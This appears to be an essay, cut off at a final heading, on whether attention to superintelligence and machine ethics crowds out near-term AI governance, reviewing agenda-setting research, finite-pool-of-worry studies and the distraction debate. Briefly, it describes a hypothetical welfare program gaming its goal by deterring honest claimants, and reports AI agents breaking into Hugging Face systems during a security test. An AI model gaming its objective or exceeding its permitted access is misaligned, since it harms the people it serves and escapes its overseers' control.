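# Does attention to superintelligence and machine ethics crowd out near-term AI governance?

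## Three agendas and the claim that they compete

Since at least the early 2010s, researchers who study the social effects of artificial intelligence have disagreed about which of its dangers deserve attention. Some work on *superintelligence*, an AI system that far outperforms humans in virtually all domains, and on the danger that people could not control it. Others work on *machine ethics*, the study of how to make machines reason or act morally and of whether machines can be moral agents at all. A larger and looser group works on *near-term AI governance*, the rules and practices for AI systems that are in use or about to be. Critics hold that superintelligence and machine ethics draw attention, people and money away from near-term governance. Defenders reply that alarm about one danger of AI makes people more willing to act on the others, or that superintelligence is itself the neglected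 subject.

### One welfare office, several questions

Suppose a welfare office buys a program that ranks benefit claims. Officials quickly pay the claims at the top and send those at the bottom to fraud investigators.

Someone who worries about superintelligence would ask mostly about this program's successors. If software far more capable than any official came to run the benefits system, could people still correct it or switch it off? Definitions of "superintelligence" vary a little. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) sets the bar at outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks, which is somewhat lower than greatly exceeding them in virtually all domains. The gravest fear is of an *existential risk*, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This fear rests largely on what *Views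 on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) calls the control problem. It is hard to get an AI system to do what people want, partly because it is hard to describe what they want in enough detail to exclude every misreading. A program told to cut unjustified payments might do so by making the application so tiresome that honest claimants give up. Officials can notice this and rewrite the instructions, but people who worry about superintelligence fear a system that could stop them.

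A specialist in machine ethics would ask what the program ought to do when one claimant is in greater need and another has waited longer, and whether anyone can write a defensible rule for that choice into software. A more philosophical question is whether a program that followed such a rule well would be a moral agent, something that could itself deserve blame. Machine ethics is easily confused with AI ethics. The AI ethics community focuses on fairness, accountability and present harm, and mostly studies what people and institutions do with machines. The AI safety community focuses on control and catastrophic risk. Bristow and colleagues count machine ethics among the fields from which the AI ethics community grew, so it does not fit neatly on the futuristic side of the dispute.

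Near-term governance splits into three kinds of work, and the welfare office needs all of them.

*Institutional decision-making* is how public bodies and firms decide to buy, deploy, oversee and withdraw AI systems. The questions here are whether the office should have bought the program, whether an official reviews each refusal with enough time to disagree with the ranking, and who has the authority to turn the program off.

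*Technical governance* consists of the tests, audits, standards and monitoring tools that make rules for AI enforceable. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists its tasks as identifying where intervention is needed, assessing whether a possible measure would work, and designing mechanisms for enforcement, incentives or compliance. In the welfare office, this could mean measuring whether the program wrongly ranks disabled claimants low, checking whether human sign-off catches those errors, and keeping a log that an inspector can trust.

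*Responsibility allocation* means deciding which people or organisations must prevent, answer for and pay for harm done through AI. If a family loses its home because the program assessed its claim incorrectly, somebody has to decide whether the vendor, the office or the ministry owes the family compensation.

Each kind of work depends on the others. An audit that finds a high error rate changes nothing if no official can suspend the program, and a right to compensation does little for a family that cannot show how the ranking led to the refusal.

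### From "false concerns" to the alarm of 2026

Bryson and Kime made an early version of the complaint in *Just an Artifact*, a paper from about 2011. They called two beliefs "false concerns", namely the fear of ambitious machines that put their own growth first and the hope that machine intelligence will carry a person or a culture beyond its natural lifespan. They wrote that such beliefs can distract people from the real dangers of AI, which are the same in kind as those of factories, advertising, weapons and political systems. In each case, the danger is that the people in control misuse it, through carelessness or malice.

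Bryson and Kime's explanation was psychological. People have long defined themselves by contrast with other animals, and so came to treat language, mathematics and reason as the essence of being human. When a machine shows some of these abilities, people identify with it too readily. They then assume it takes part in society and wants power as humans do, or they give it too much weight when balancing their obligations. Yet IBM's chess program Deep Blue, their example, contained no representation of power or of human society. The diagnosis applies equally to fear of superintelligence and to treating machines as moral agents. Their model of sensible practice was the routine institutional decision-making of credit-card companies, whose software flags unusual purchases and whose human staff then telephone the customer to check.

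Bryson and Kime claimed only that the false concerns could displace the real ones, and did not try to show that this had happened. Their argument about internet worms also proves less than it first appears to. They observed that worms can monopolise processors with no more intent than a bomb has when it destroys a city. That is a good reason not to attribute motives to worms, but it is also a reason to think that software can do great damage without motives. A badly specified goal is enough to create the control problem.

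Crawford and Calo (2016) made the complaint more specific in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, arguing that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already used in hospitals, courtrooms, banks and hiring. They also argued that there was no agreed method for assessing the sustained effects of such systems on human populations. The article appeared in *Nature* in the same week that the White House released a report on the future of AI, which followed four workshops that Crawford and Calo had helped to organise.

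Crawford and Calo found three existing responses to concerns about AI, and thought all of them valuable but insufficient even in combination. Companies complied with laws and industry practice, often only after a scandal. Designers consulted likely users and built their values into a product, which helps little in deciding whether anyone should build the product at all. Commentators ran thought experiments. The most discussed was the machine that ends up ruling or destroying humanity. Another was the trolley problem, a puzzle from 1967 in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Commentators had revived it to ask whom a self-driving car should spare. Crawford and Calo objected to superintelligence and to a popular form of machine ethics in the same passage, because they thought both framed the subject too narrowly. The trolley problem does little to settle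 how safe a car must be before it may use public roads, or whether the money would be better spent on public transport.

Their remedy was "social-systems analysis", which traces the effects of an AI system on all parties, from conception through to regulation. One of their cases shows the kind of error it might catch. A machine-learning technique for predicting complications among pneumonia patients worked well in most situations, but it advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so the records the software learned from rarely showed them as needing further care. No amount of moral reasoning inside the program would have fixed this, because somebody had to know the hospital's admission rule.

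Crawford and Calo made a strong case that a gap existed but a much weaker case for what caused it. They did not compare research effort before and after interest in superintelligence grew. They also offered other explanations, noting that companies were relatively free to field-test their systems on the public and that even researchers who dismissed superintelligence altogether were enthusiastic about putting lightly tested systems into social institutions. Their request that governments, foundations and companies invest much more in social-systems analysis does not depend on which explanation is right.

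The quarrel reached a wide public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also called for new regulators, auditing and certification, and liability for harm caused by AI, all of which are near-term governance by any reasonable reading. Nine days later the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) published a reply from the researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a critical 2021 paper on large language models. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, but held that talk of "powerful digital minds" had overshadowed these recommendations and that the letter addressed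 no ongoing harm, such as the exploitation of workers. They added that accountability lies with the builders of AI, not with the artefacts. The signatories and these critics therefore disagreed less about rules than about the reasons for them and who would gain from those reasons.

At the end of May 2023, leading scientists and the heads of major AI companies signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). *Nature* responded in June with an editorial urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday while AI posed risks today. In *Nature and the Machines* (2023), Price and Connelly, a past and a serving head of Cambridge research centres on such risks, found it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once.

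The sides had not moved much by 2025. In a September position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) objected to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence received while existing models already needed governing, though they said they also took long-term risks seriously. On 22 October the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reported almost 65,000 signatures within the month. The statement left out the auditing, certification and liability measures that had accompanied the call for a pause in 2023. It is therefore a better example than the 2023 letter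 of superintelligence advocacy with no near-term governance attached.

In autumn 2026, the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, renewed public alarm about human extinction and revived an old objection. Jack Stilgoe, a science policy specialist quoted in Prospect magazine, warned that rules built around a "future fantasy" would mean giving up on governing the technology that already exists.

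### Why "near-term against long-term" misleads

Journalists and researchers often describe these agendas as a contest between near-term and long-term concerns, though the labels have never fitted well. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Prunkl and Whittlestone found that writers used them for clusters of issues that mix several dimensions: when a problem arises, how capable the AI is, how severe the harm is and how soon its consequences follow. Even a single author might define "near-term" by date and "long-term" by technical capability. They suggested that this division may have led researchers to neglect effects that fall between the immediate and the very distant.

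Bristow and colleagues add that bias and discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future, which makes "near-term" an odd name for them, while failures of control may do significant harm within a decade, if they have not done so already. The terms also favour one side, since "long-term" suggests foresight and "near-term" a lack of it. A failure of control has since harmed an identifiable company. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an OpenAI security test, as the evaluation organisation METR reported the following month.

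In the phrase "near-term AI governance", "near-term" is best taken to describe the systems a rule covers, rather than when the worst harm will come. A requirement to test today's most powerful models for signs that they might evade control counts as near-term governance, even if the officials who wrote it were thinking of superintelligence.

### What near-term governance would have to lose

*Crowding out* occurs when one issue receives less attention than it would have if another issue had not gained attention. The opposite is a *spillover*, in which attention to one issue raises attention to another. Both definitions compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe, and casual versions of the argument get this comparison wrong.

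In an invented example, newspapers publish 100 articles a month on AI in welfare offices, courts and hiring, and 20 on superintelligence. After a public alarm, they publish 150 and 400. The near-term share falls from 83 per cent to 27 per cent, which suggests displacement, but the number of near-term articles rises by half, which suggests the reverse. Neither change measures the alarm's effect, which depends on how many near-term articles newspapers would have published without it. If they would have published 200, because more offices were buying AI anyway, the alarm crowded out 50. If they would have published 120, it produced a spillover of 30.

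| What near-term governance might lose | What one could count |
|---|---|
| Public concern | Survey answers about bias, job loss or wrongful decisions by AI |
| News coverage | Articles and broadcasts on systems in use |
| Laws | Bills, enacted duties and orders that apply to such systems |
| Staff | People in regulators, public institutes and standards bodies who work on them |
| Money | Grants and budgets for research, audits and enforcement |

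The critics were concerned about different losses. Bryson and Kime wrote about society's attention in general, Crawford and Calo about researchers and their funders, and Stilgoe about the content of regulation. A finding about one of these may not apply to the others. For example, a person can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about a cancelled benefit, but a foundation with a fixed budget can only spend more on one problem by spending less on others.

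The answer may also differ between parts of near-term governance. A government that hires engineers to test the most powerful models has expanded its technical governance, but its welfare office may still employ nobody who can understand an audit.

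## How limited attention displaces issues, and when it does not

The idea that one issue crowds out another comes from older research on how social problems gain and lose public attention. Almost none of that research is about AI, and it supports the crowding-out claim only in some cases. Where attention has a hard limit, as on a newspaper's front page, a new issue does push out an old one, but new worries don't seem to displace old ones in the same way.

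### Public arenas

Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, treated public attention as a scarce resource. They argued that people define and debate problems in "public arenas", such as the news media, and that each arena has a *carrying capacity*, a limit on how many problems it can deal with at once. Because far more problems exist than the arenas can hold, people who promote a problem have to compete to get it into an arena, and then need sustained drama to keep it there. In Geels and Penna's summary of the model, which Hudson quotes in *Celebrity status*, a few problems reach "celebrity status", a larger number get some attention because professionals and activists keep them alive, and most stay at the margins.

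The model predicts that a new problem will displace another, but not that it will displace the one most closely related to it. Applied to AI, the complaint would be that superintelligence has taken a prominent place in public attention that wrongful benefit decisions might otherwise have had. But if superintelligence dropped out of the news tomorrow, its place could just as easily go to a war or a budget crisis.

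Hilgartner and Bosk also described an opposing effect, which the crowding-out claim omits. Arenas are linked, so attention to a problem in one can increase attention to it in another. For example, a newspaper investigation can prompt a parliamentary hearing, which gives the newspaper another story. Attention to a problem can therefore grow for some time before limited capacity constrains it.

Compassion may also be limited. *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (Zhu, 1992) describes the view that people first attend to problems that affect them directly and may have little "surplus compassion" left for the rest. Most people will never have a benefit claim ranked by a program, so on this view their concern for those who do would give way first. Human extinction, if they believe in the danger, is a problem that affects them directly. This is probably the best reason the older theory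 offers for expecting concern about superintelligence to displace concern about present harms in particular.

### Zhu's zero-sum model

Zhu turned the idea of limited capacity into a testable model. He divided the public agenda into five parts, held by interest groups, the media, the audience, individual policymakers and government as a whole, and argued that capacity shrinks from the first to the last. Interest groups can raise a great many issues, but an American network newscast of the time ran for about 22 minutes and held 12 to 15 stories. Government is limited by its budget, where money for one purpose is unavailable for another.

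Zhu conceded that cable television and specialist newsletters had increased the volume of news, but he doubted that they had increased how much the audience could take in. People named no more than four or five important issues on average, even when surveys let them name as many as they liked.

His equation describes how public concern about one issue changes from week to week:

ΔP = b × Σ(M × Qᵢ) − c × Σ(Nᵢ × P)

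P is the percentage of the public who name the issue as the country's most important problem, ΔP is the change in that percentage, and M is the number of news stories about the issue. For each rival issue i, Qᵢ is the percentage who name it and Nᵢ is the number of stories about it. Σ means the sum over all rivals, and b and c are strengths that the researcher estimates from the data. The percentages and story counts on the right come from the previous week.

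Zhu called the first half of the equation recruitment, in which coverage of an issue wins over people who had been concerned about something else. The second half is defection, in which coverage of a rival issue draws people away. Because the model multiplies coverage by audience, coverage has more effect when there are more people to win over. Twenty stories on the budget deficit will recruit ten times as many people from concern about a war when 30 per cent of the public name the war as their concern as when 3 per cent do. In the model, people can become concerned about a new issue only by dropping another.

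Zhu tested this on the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the economic recession, the three issues Americans named most often between June 1990 and April 1991. He counted stories on the front page of *The New York Times* and on three networks' evening news for 48 weeks, and compared the counts with sixteen national polls.

With three issues, there are six ways that news about one could affect public concern about another. Two of these effects were significant and in the predicted direction. Deficit news drew people away from concern about the war, mostly around the federal government shutdown of October 1990. War news drew people away from concern about the deficit, first when Iraq invaded Kuwait and again as the allied military build-up intensified. Two more effects were significant but in the opposite direction. News about the deficit or the war increased concern about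 the recession, which Zhu attributed to reporters on both subjects often speculating about damage to the economy. Recession news seemed to draw people away from the other two issues, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance. Zhu counted these last two effects as support and concluded that four of the six relationships were competitive, though a stricter reader would count only the two that were significant in the predicted direction.

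The test has other weaknesses, some of which Zhu pointed out. His three issues made up only 40 per cent of the poll answers, and national totals cannot show whether any particular person switched from one concern to another. He also had to interpolate values for the weeks between polls. The survey question is a more serious problem. If each respondent names a single most important problem, the percentages must add up to 100, so one issue can gain only if others lose. The result would be zero-sum even if respondents had become more worried about everything.

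Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, analysed Gallup's "most important problem" polls from 1958 to 2020 and found that issues on the American public agenda essentially competed with one another, in a balance that did not change over the period. They also found some cooperation, in which concern about two issues rises together. Cooperation was more likely between issues involving "postmaterialistic" values, roughly those about rights and quality of life, while issues of material security were more likely to compete. Job loss through AI would belong with material security and discrimination by software probably would not, so these findings don't support a single prediction for near-term AI governance.

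Displacement can also be real but small. In Conlon's experiment on attention and persuasion, information about one attribute of an option made participants 69 per cent more responsive to that attribute and 10 per cent less responsive to the others. The large majority of participants already knew the information, so it seems to have worked mainly by redirecting their attention. The experiment's setting is very different from national politics, but it measures displacement within individuals, which Zhu's totals could not.

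### Legislatures and policy windows

Politicians have limited attention too, and Zhu cites the political scientist Robert Eyestone, who observed that they often prefer to take one problem at a time. Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner developed a similar point about American government in *The Politics of Attention* (2005). Committees and agencies work on many subjects at once, but a major policy change usually needs the leaders and the full legislature, who can take up only a few subjects, more or less one at a time. Policy on an issue may change only slightly for years while specialists handle it, then change greatly within months once the leaders turn to it.

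Crowding out should therefore be more likely at the top of government than lower down. A superintelligence bill could use up the debating time that a bill on benefits software needed. It would be less likely to interrupt a committee's routine inquiry into the same software, unless the committee had to lend staff to work on the bill.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains the timing of policy change. Kingdon distinguished the problems that people recognise, the proposals that specialists have worked out, and the political circumstances, such as a change of government or a shift in national mood. A *policy window* is a short period in which advocates have a chance to join all three and get a proposal adopted, and most proposals wait years for one.

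Advocates can use a policy window that a different problem opened. If alarm about superintelligence makes ministers want an AI bill, officials who have already drafted a duty to audit benefits software can offer it for inclusion. Without a draft, they may see ministers legislate on something else and then lose interest in AI. Kingdon also noticed that success in one field could make success easier in the next, as when the deregulation of American airlines helped advocates of deregulation in trucking. His theory is more useful for explaining old laws than for predicting new ones, since observers often recognise a window only after someone has used it to pass a law.

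### Worry is not the same as attention

So far, "attention" has meant what people read, discuss and think about. Worry is how much a threat troubles them, and a person can go months without reading about floods and still worry about them. Attention and worry can move in different directions, though critics of superintelligence talk often treat them as the same thing.

According to the *finite pool of worry* hypothesis, people have limited emotional resources for worry, so more worry about one threat leaves less for others. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed it in the 1990s to explain swings in concern about the environment. After the 2008 recession, researchers reported that economic fears had displaced concern about climate change. COVID-19 was a harder test of the hypothesis, because a frightening new threat arrived suddenly and almost everywhere.

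*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports two surveys of the same 1,858 UK residents, in April 2019 and June 2020. Their answers to three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly. The average answer to the fourth, about "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. Three months into lockdown, 55 per cent thought climate change was the bigger threat to the future of the world, while 33 per cent chose COVID-19. They split almost evenly on which was the bigger threat to the UK.

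Attention to climate, by contrast, fell. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million tweets from the UK. The share containing the word "climate" dropped by more than half, from 0.145 per cent in the year to February 2020 to 0.064 per cent between March and August.

Stable concern might still conceal some displacement. School strikes, Australian wildfires and a new British commitment to net-zero emissions all came in the fourteen months between the surveys, and could have raised concern just as the pandemic lowered it. Evensen and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because only 3 per cent of respondents said that they or a relative had taken part in the school strikes. This is weak evidence, since events can affect people who only read about them. Stronger evidence is that having heard of the strikes, the wildfires or similar events did not correlate significantly with any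 change in how serious respondents thought climate change was. Another limitation is that the survey questions were about whether climate change was real and serious, which is close to, but not the same as, whether respondents worried about it.

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) measured worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China. Weber was one of the researchers, so this was partly a test of her own idea. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change fell but worry about climate change did not. The researchers concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but found limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

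The team's earlier poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), describes a dataset of 15,000 survey responses gathered between December 2019 and August 2020, another 5,000 from a representative American sample, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. In the supplement to the preprint, higher COVID-19 case numbers were associated with slightly more worry about climate change and slightly less thought about it. Worry about the economy rose several times as steeply. The poster summed up the results as "worry begets worry", which overstates them. For instance, it reported that rising case numbers increased worry about terrorism, but the supplement shows no measurable change.

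In the American sample, people who scored one point higher on worry about COVID-19 scored about half a point higher on worry about climate change, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology, age and income. Some people worry more than others in general, so this comparison does little to show that one worry caused the other. The poster's follow-up of individuals is more persuasive. When a person's worry about COVID-19 rose, their worry about climate change tended to rise too.

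A before-and-after comparison can easily mislead about whether one concern has displaced another. In *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry' for climate change?*, Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022) used data from 7,998 respondents in a Norwegian panel and found a small but significant fall in worry about climate change during the pandemic, as the hypothesis predicts. But climate worry fell no more among people who worried that they or a relative would catch the virus than among everyone else, so fear of infection did not appear to be the cause.

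Studies of Twitter lend the hypothesis more support. Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, found fewer tweets about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher, although more people were using Twitter. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) reports that climate tweets also expressed less fear and anxiety during surges of the virus. This link was strongest in 2020 and weaker in the next two years. But tweets only record what people chose to write. People may have stayed afraid of climate change while posting about something else, and those who kept posting about it during a surge may have been unusually calm. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, offers some evidence from outside the pandemic, citing findings that climate worry falls during armed conflicts.

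If the pandemic is a fair guide, people alarmed about superintelligence would worry about wrongful benefit decisions about as much as before, but would read and talk about those decisions less. Researchers have begun to test directly whether worry holds steady, using headlines about AI. The loss of attention could still matter a good deal, because a minister is more likely to respond to a scandal that fills the newspapers than to steady concern in a survey.

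### How attention to one issue can help another

Superintelligence and benefits software are both AI topics, unlike climate change and COVID-19, which are separate subjects. When two issues share a topic, attention to one can increase attention to the other. Zhu's recession result is an example, because reporters could hardly cover a war or a deficit without mentioning the economy. He also cites research in which news coverage of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases was either independent or mutually reinforcing. Sisco and colleagues found that weeks with more news about COVID-19 had less about climate change and terrorism but more about the economy and unemployment. A shared topic seems to help when reporters find the link hard to leave out, but they can easily write about superintelligence without mentioning a welfare office.

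Issues can also compete more strongly for attention when they share a topic. Jang and Park (2017), in *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, studied online news, blogs and Twitter for four months after the 2014 *Sewol* ferry disaster in South Korea. They found that attention to the Korean government and attention to another target of blame displaced each other, as people discussing the same disaster disputed who had caused it. The researchers who answered the 2023 pause letter feared something similar, that talk of powerful machines would draw attention away from the companies that build them.

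Attention to one issue can also help another through shared institutions. A parliament that creates an AI committee because its members fear superintelligence will then have staff who can also question a ministry about its benefits software. But those staff have limited time. Suppose a regulator has ten inspectors for public-sector software, including benefits software. Ministers give it twenty more to examine the most powerful models, and the head of the regulator moves four of the original ten to join them. The regulator now has three times as many inspectors, but only six still inspect public-sector software. Whether an institution built for one purpose helps with another depends on who controls its staff and which work they must do first.

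Finally, AI coverage may grow overall. A newspaper that hires three AI reporters during an alarm about superintelligence will still employ them in quieter weeks, when they may look into the welfare office. Even if the newspaper's total carrying capacity is fixed, AI coverage of every kind can expand together by taking space from other subjects, perhaps housing or sport.

### Counting what an alarm displaced

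Displacement is hard to detect when total coverage is growing, because neither the share nor the number of stories on an issue is enough to tell how many would have appeared without the competing topic. In a hypothetical country, interest in superintelligence surges, and within a year the number of AI stories rises from 100 a month to 200, while the number on present harms rises from 60 to 90. The share on present harms falls from 60 per cent to 45 per cent even though their number grows by half. These figures are consistent with at least three different effects of the surge on coverage of present harms.

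| Monthly stories on present harms without the surge | Stories with the surge | Effect of the surge |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 90 | 20 displaced |
| 90 | 90 | none |
| 75 | 90 | 15 added |

The share is more informative when the total cannot grow. On a front page with room for eight stories, a falling share means a falling count. The share is less informative on social media, where the total can change quickly. For example, the British figures for "climate" tweets are shares, so they would have fallen if the number of climate tweets had stayed constant while people wrote more about everything else. Smirnov and Hsieh used a count of climate tweets, which avoids that problem.

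To estimate how many present-harm stories would have run without the surge, a researcher could extend the earlier trend. If these stories had climbed from 10 a month to 60 over the year before the surge, another year of the same growth would have brought them to 110. An actual count of 90 would then mean that the surge displaced 20. But the growth might have slowed or stopped anyway. Downs (1972) argued that public interest in most American domestic crises goes through a cycle, rising and then giving way to boredom, mostly regardless of changes in the problem itself. If readers were already tiring of stories about biased software, 75 may be a better estimate than 110, which would mean that the surge added 15. Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991), in *AIDS in the 1980s*, argued that explaining how issues rise and fall requires both this cycle and competition among issues, since competition helps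 to drive the cycle. That makes the two harder to separate in a single series of monthly counts.

A second country could serve as a comparison if its coverage of present harms had followed the same trend before the surge and it had no surge of its own. Such a country may be hard to find, because newspapers everywhere report on the same few AI companies.

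## The distraction argument and the replies to it

Few people on either side of the public debate have tried to measure what attention to superintelligence has displaced. Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, complained that people asserted or denied this displacement with equal confidence and that hardly anyone looked for evidence.

The *distraction argument* holds that talk of existential risk from AI draws attention and resources away from present harms. Its supporters usually claim both that attention has moved and that it has moved to something less deserving. Crowding out involves only the first claim. A fire alarm in a burning building, for example, takes people's attention from their work but is not a distraction.

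### What the critics say

The best-known version of the distraction argument is Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to develop AI, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also argued that this image allows a narrow group of executives and technologists to dominate the debate.

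Others were blunter about motives. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, told Fast Company in May 2023 that Geoffrey Hinton was distracting people from more pressing threats. Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, had just left Google to warn that the technology could learn how to destroy humanity. A month later, in a remark that Grunewald quotes, Whittaker called such warnings a "ghost story" that served to hijack attention from the problem regulators needed to solve. Timnit Gebru, whom Google had dismissed in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on AI's harms to marginalised people, considered the warnings a diversion by some of the same people who were investing heavily in AI companies. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) argued that talk of superintelligence turns questions about corporate accountability and displaced workers into abstract puzzles about consciousness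 and control.

Some critics object to the very concept of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Mueller's article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes AGI as an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* argues that AGI is too poorly defined to guide research or policy. It cites a poll by AAAI, a scientific society for AI, in which 77 per cent preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. But researchers' preferences about their own goals don't show that anyone in government was distracted.

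### Four supposed effects

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, assembled the argument from editorials, interviews and blog posts, and set it out in two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - (a) it increases hype and investment;
   - (b) technology executives dominate public debate on AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
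   - (c) AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - (d) political leaders focus legislation on possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.

If both premises are true, it follows that talk of existential risk distracts from present harm. The first premise fails if any of the four effects is missing, but a critic could drop that effect and rely on the others. Swoboda and colleagues ask of each effect whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harm.

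They have a stake in the debate. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call for a prohibition. Much of their evidence comes from Grunewald, who disclosed that he worked in AI governance and was closer to the existential-risk camp. Their reasoning may still be sound, but their choice of examples deserves scrutiny.

Swoboda and colleagues cite the 2024 AI Index report, which put funding for generative AI at $25.2 billion, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. They find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase, and suggest that ChatGPT made investors keener on AI and other people more afraid of it. That is plausible, but the fear could also have contributed to the increase.

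AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that claims about AGI's power to transform society are central to how companies pitch to investors. It refers to the start-up Safe Superintelligence, which *The Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2025 to be worth $30 billion. But investors who back a company because it promises superintelligence are not necessarily responding to warnings about it. Critics tend to merge the promise and the warning because both describe the technology as immensely powerful, but evidence that the promise raises money doesn't show that the warning does too.

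Extra investment would not necessarily distract anyone either, since it could pay for work on both present and future risks. Branko Marcetic describes a more direct harm in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), arguing that overstating what AI can do has encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready, and makes people unfamiliar with the technology more likely to accept its mistakes. Officials who thought their ranking program was close to superhuman might well check its refusals less carefully. Hype would then harm claimants even if nobody had stopped paying attention to them.

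The claim about executives is harder to assess. Heads of AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but so did academics, politicians and philanthropists. Swoboda and colleagues add that executives dominate policy debates in many industries, usually by playing risks down, as tobacco and energy companies did. This is a good reply to the idea that talk of extinction gave executives their influence, since powerful companies would have had ministers' attention anyway. The list of signatories is weaker evidence against the idea that executives dominate the debate, because it shows who agreed with a sentence, not whom ministers met or reporters telephoned. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* draws a different lesson from tobacco, that an industry can shape regulation without writing every rule, by influencing which risks get attention and whose expertise counts.

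Events in the autumn of 2026 gave the complaint some support. On 9 September, Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that it was "not unreasonable" to put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent, and the presenter replied only "Wow". Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* describes this exchange and quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objected to how journalists presented expertise, believing people from the industry too readily while putting critics in what she called the "sceptics box". Ball (2026) argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes someone a less reliable commentator on AI.

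But the people at the centre of that alarm were not executives arguing for self-regulation. Hinton had left Google three years earlier, and Jacob Coxon was a researcher who accused both Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives. The critics would have a stronger case if they said that people who have worked at AI companies, including those who have turned against them, dominate the debate.

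Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that companies consistently frame debate around the future. They point to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in February 2024 called biased and historically inaccurate images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. They also cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. Neither example proves much, because a company in the middle of a scandal has to talk about it, and OpenAI could have discouraged staff from talking to regulators while its leaders warned the public about extinction. A better test would compare how much time executives spent on present and future risks in several years of speeches and testimony.

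Swoboda and colleagues also think distraction would be a risky strategy, because a company that tells the public its product is dangerous invites regulation. Loi and colleagues, the AlgorithmWatch team, see less risk. They argue that a company's profits are safe if superintelligence stays under control and irrelevant if it doesn't, whereas liability for wrongful benefit decisions could cost the company money next year. Both sides reason from companies' incentives, which are a poor substitute for evidence of what companies have done.

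The last supposed effect is on legislators. O'Sullivan draws one conclusion from the American executive order of 2023 and Swoboda and colleagues draw the opposite one, since the order gave its strictest duties to the most powerful models but also covered bias, fraud and job losses. Loi and colleagues trace a possible route of influence through staff. In 2022 a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is evidence of access, but it doesn't show that the senators neglected anything as a result.

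By autumn 2026, alarm seemed to have moved few American legislators in any direction, which was a problem for this premise. Truthout reported that widespread panic had led to little legislation because lawmakers were afraid of handicapping American companies and yielding ground to China. According to Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026), President Trump called the AI apocalypse a "hoax" and told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins". The *Nature* editorial was probably right that belief in AI's power can weaken support for regulation, but Trump's remarks suggest that this belief does not depend on fear of extinction.

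### Whether limited attention works both ways

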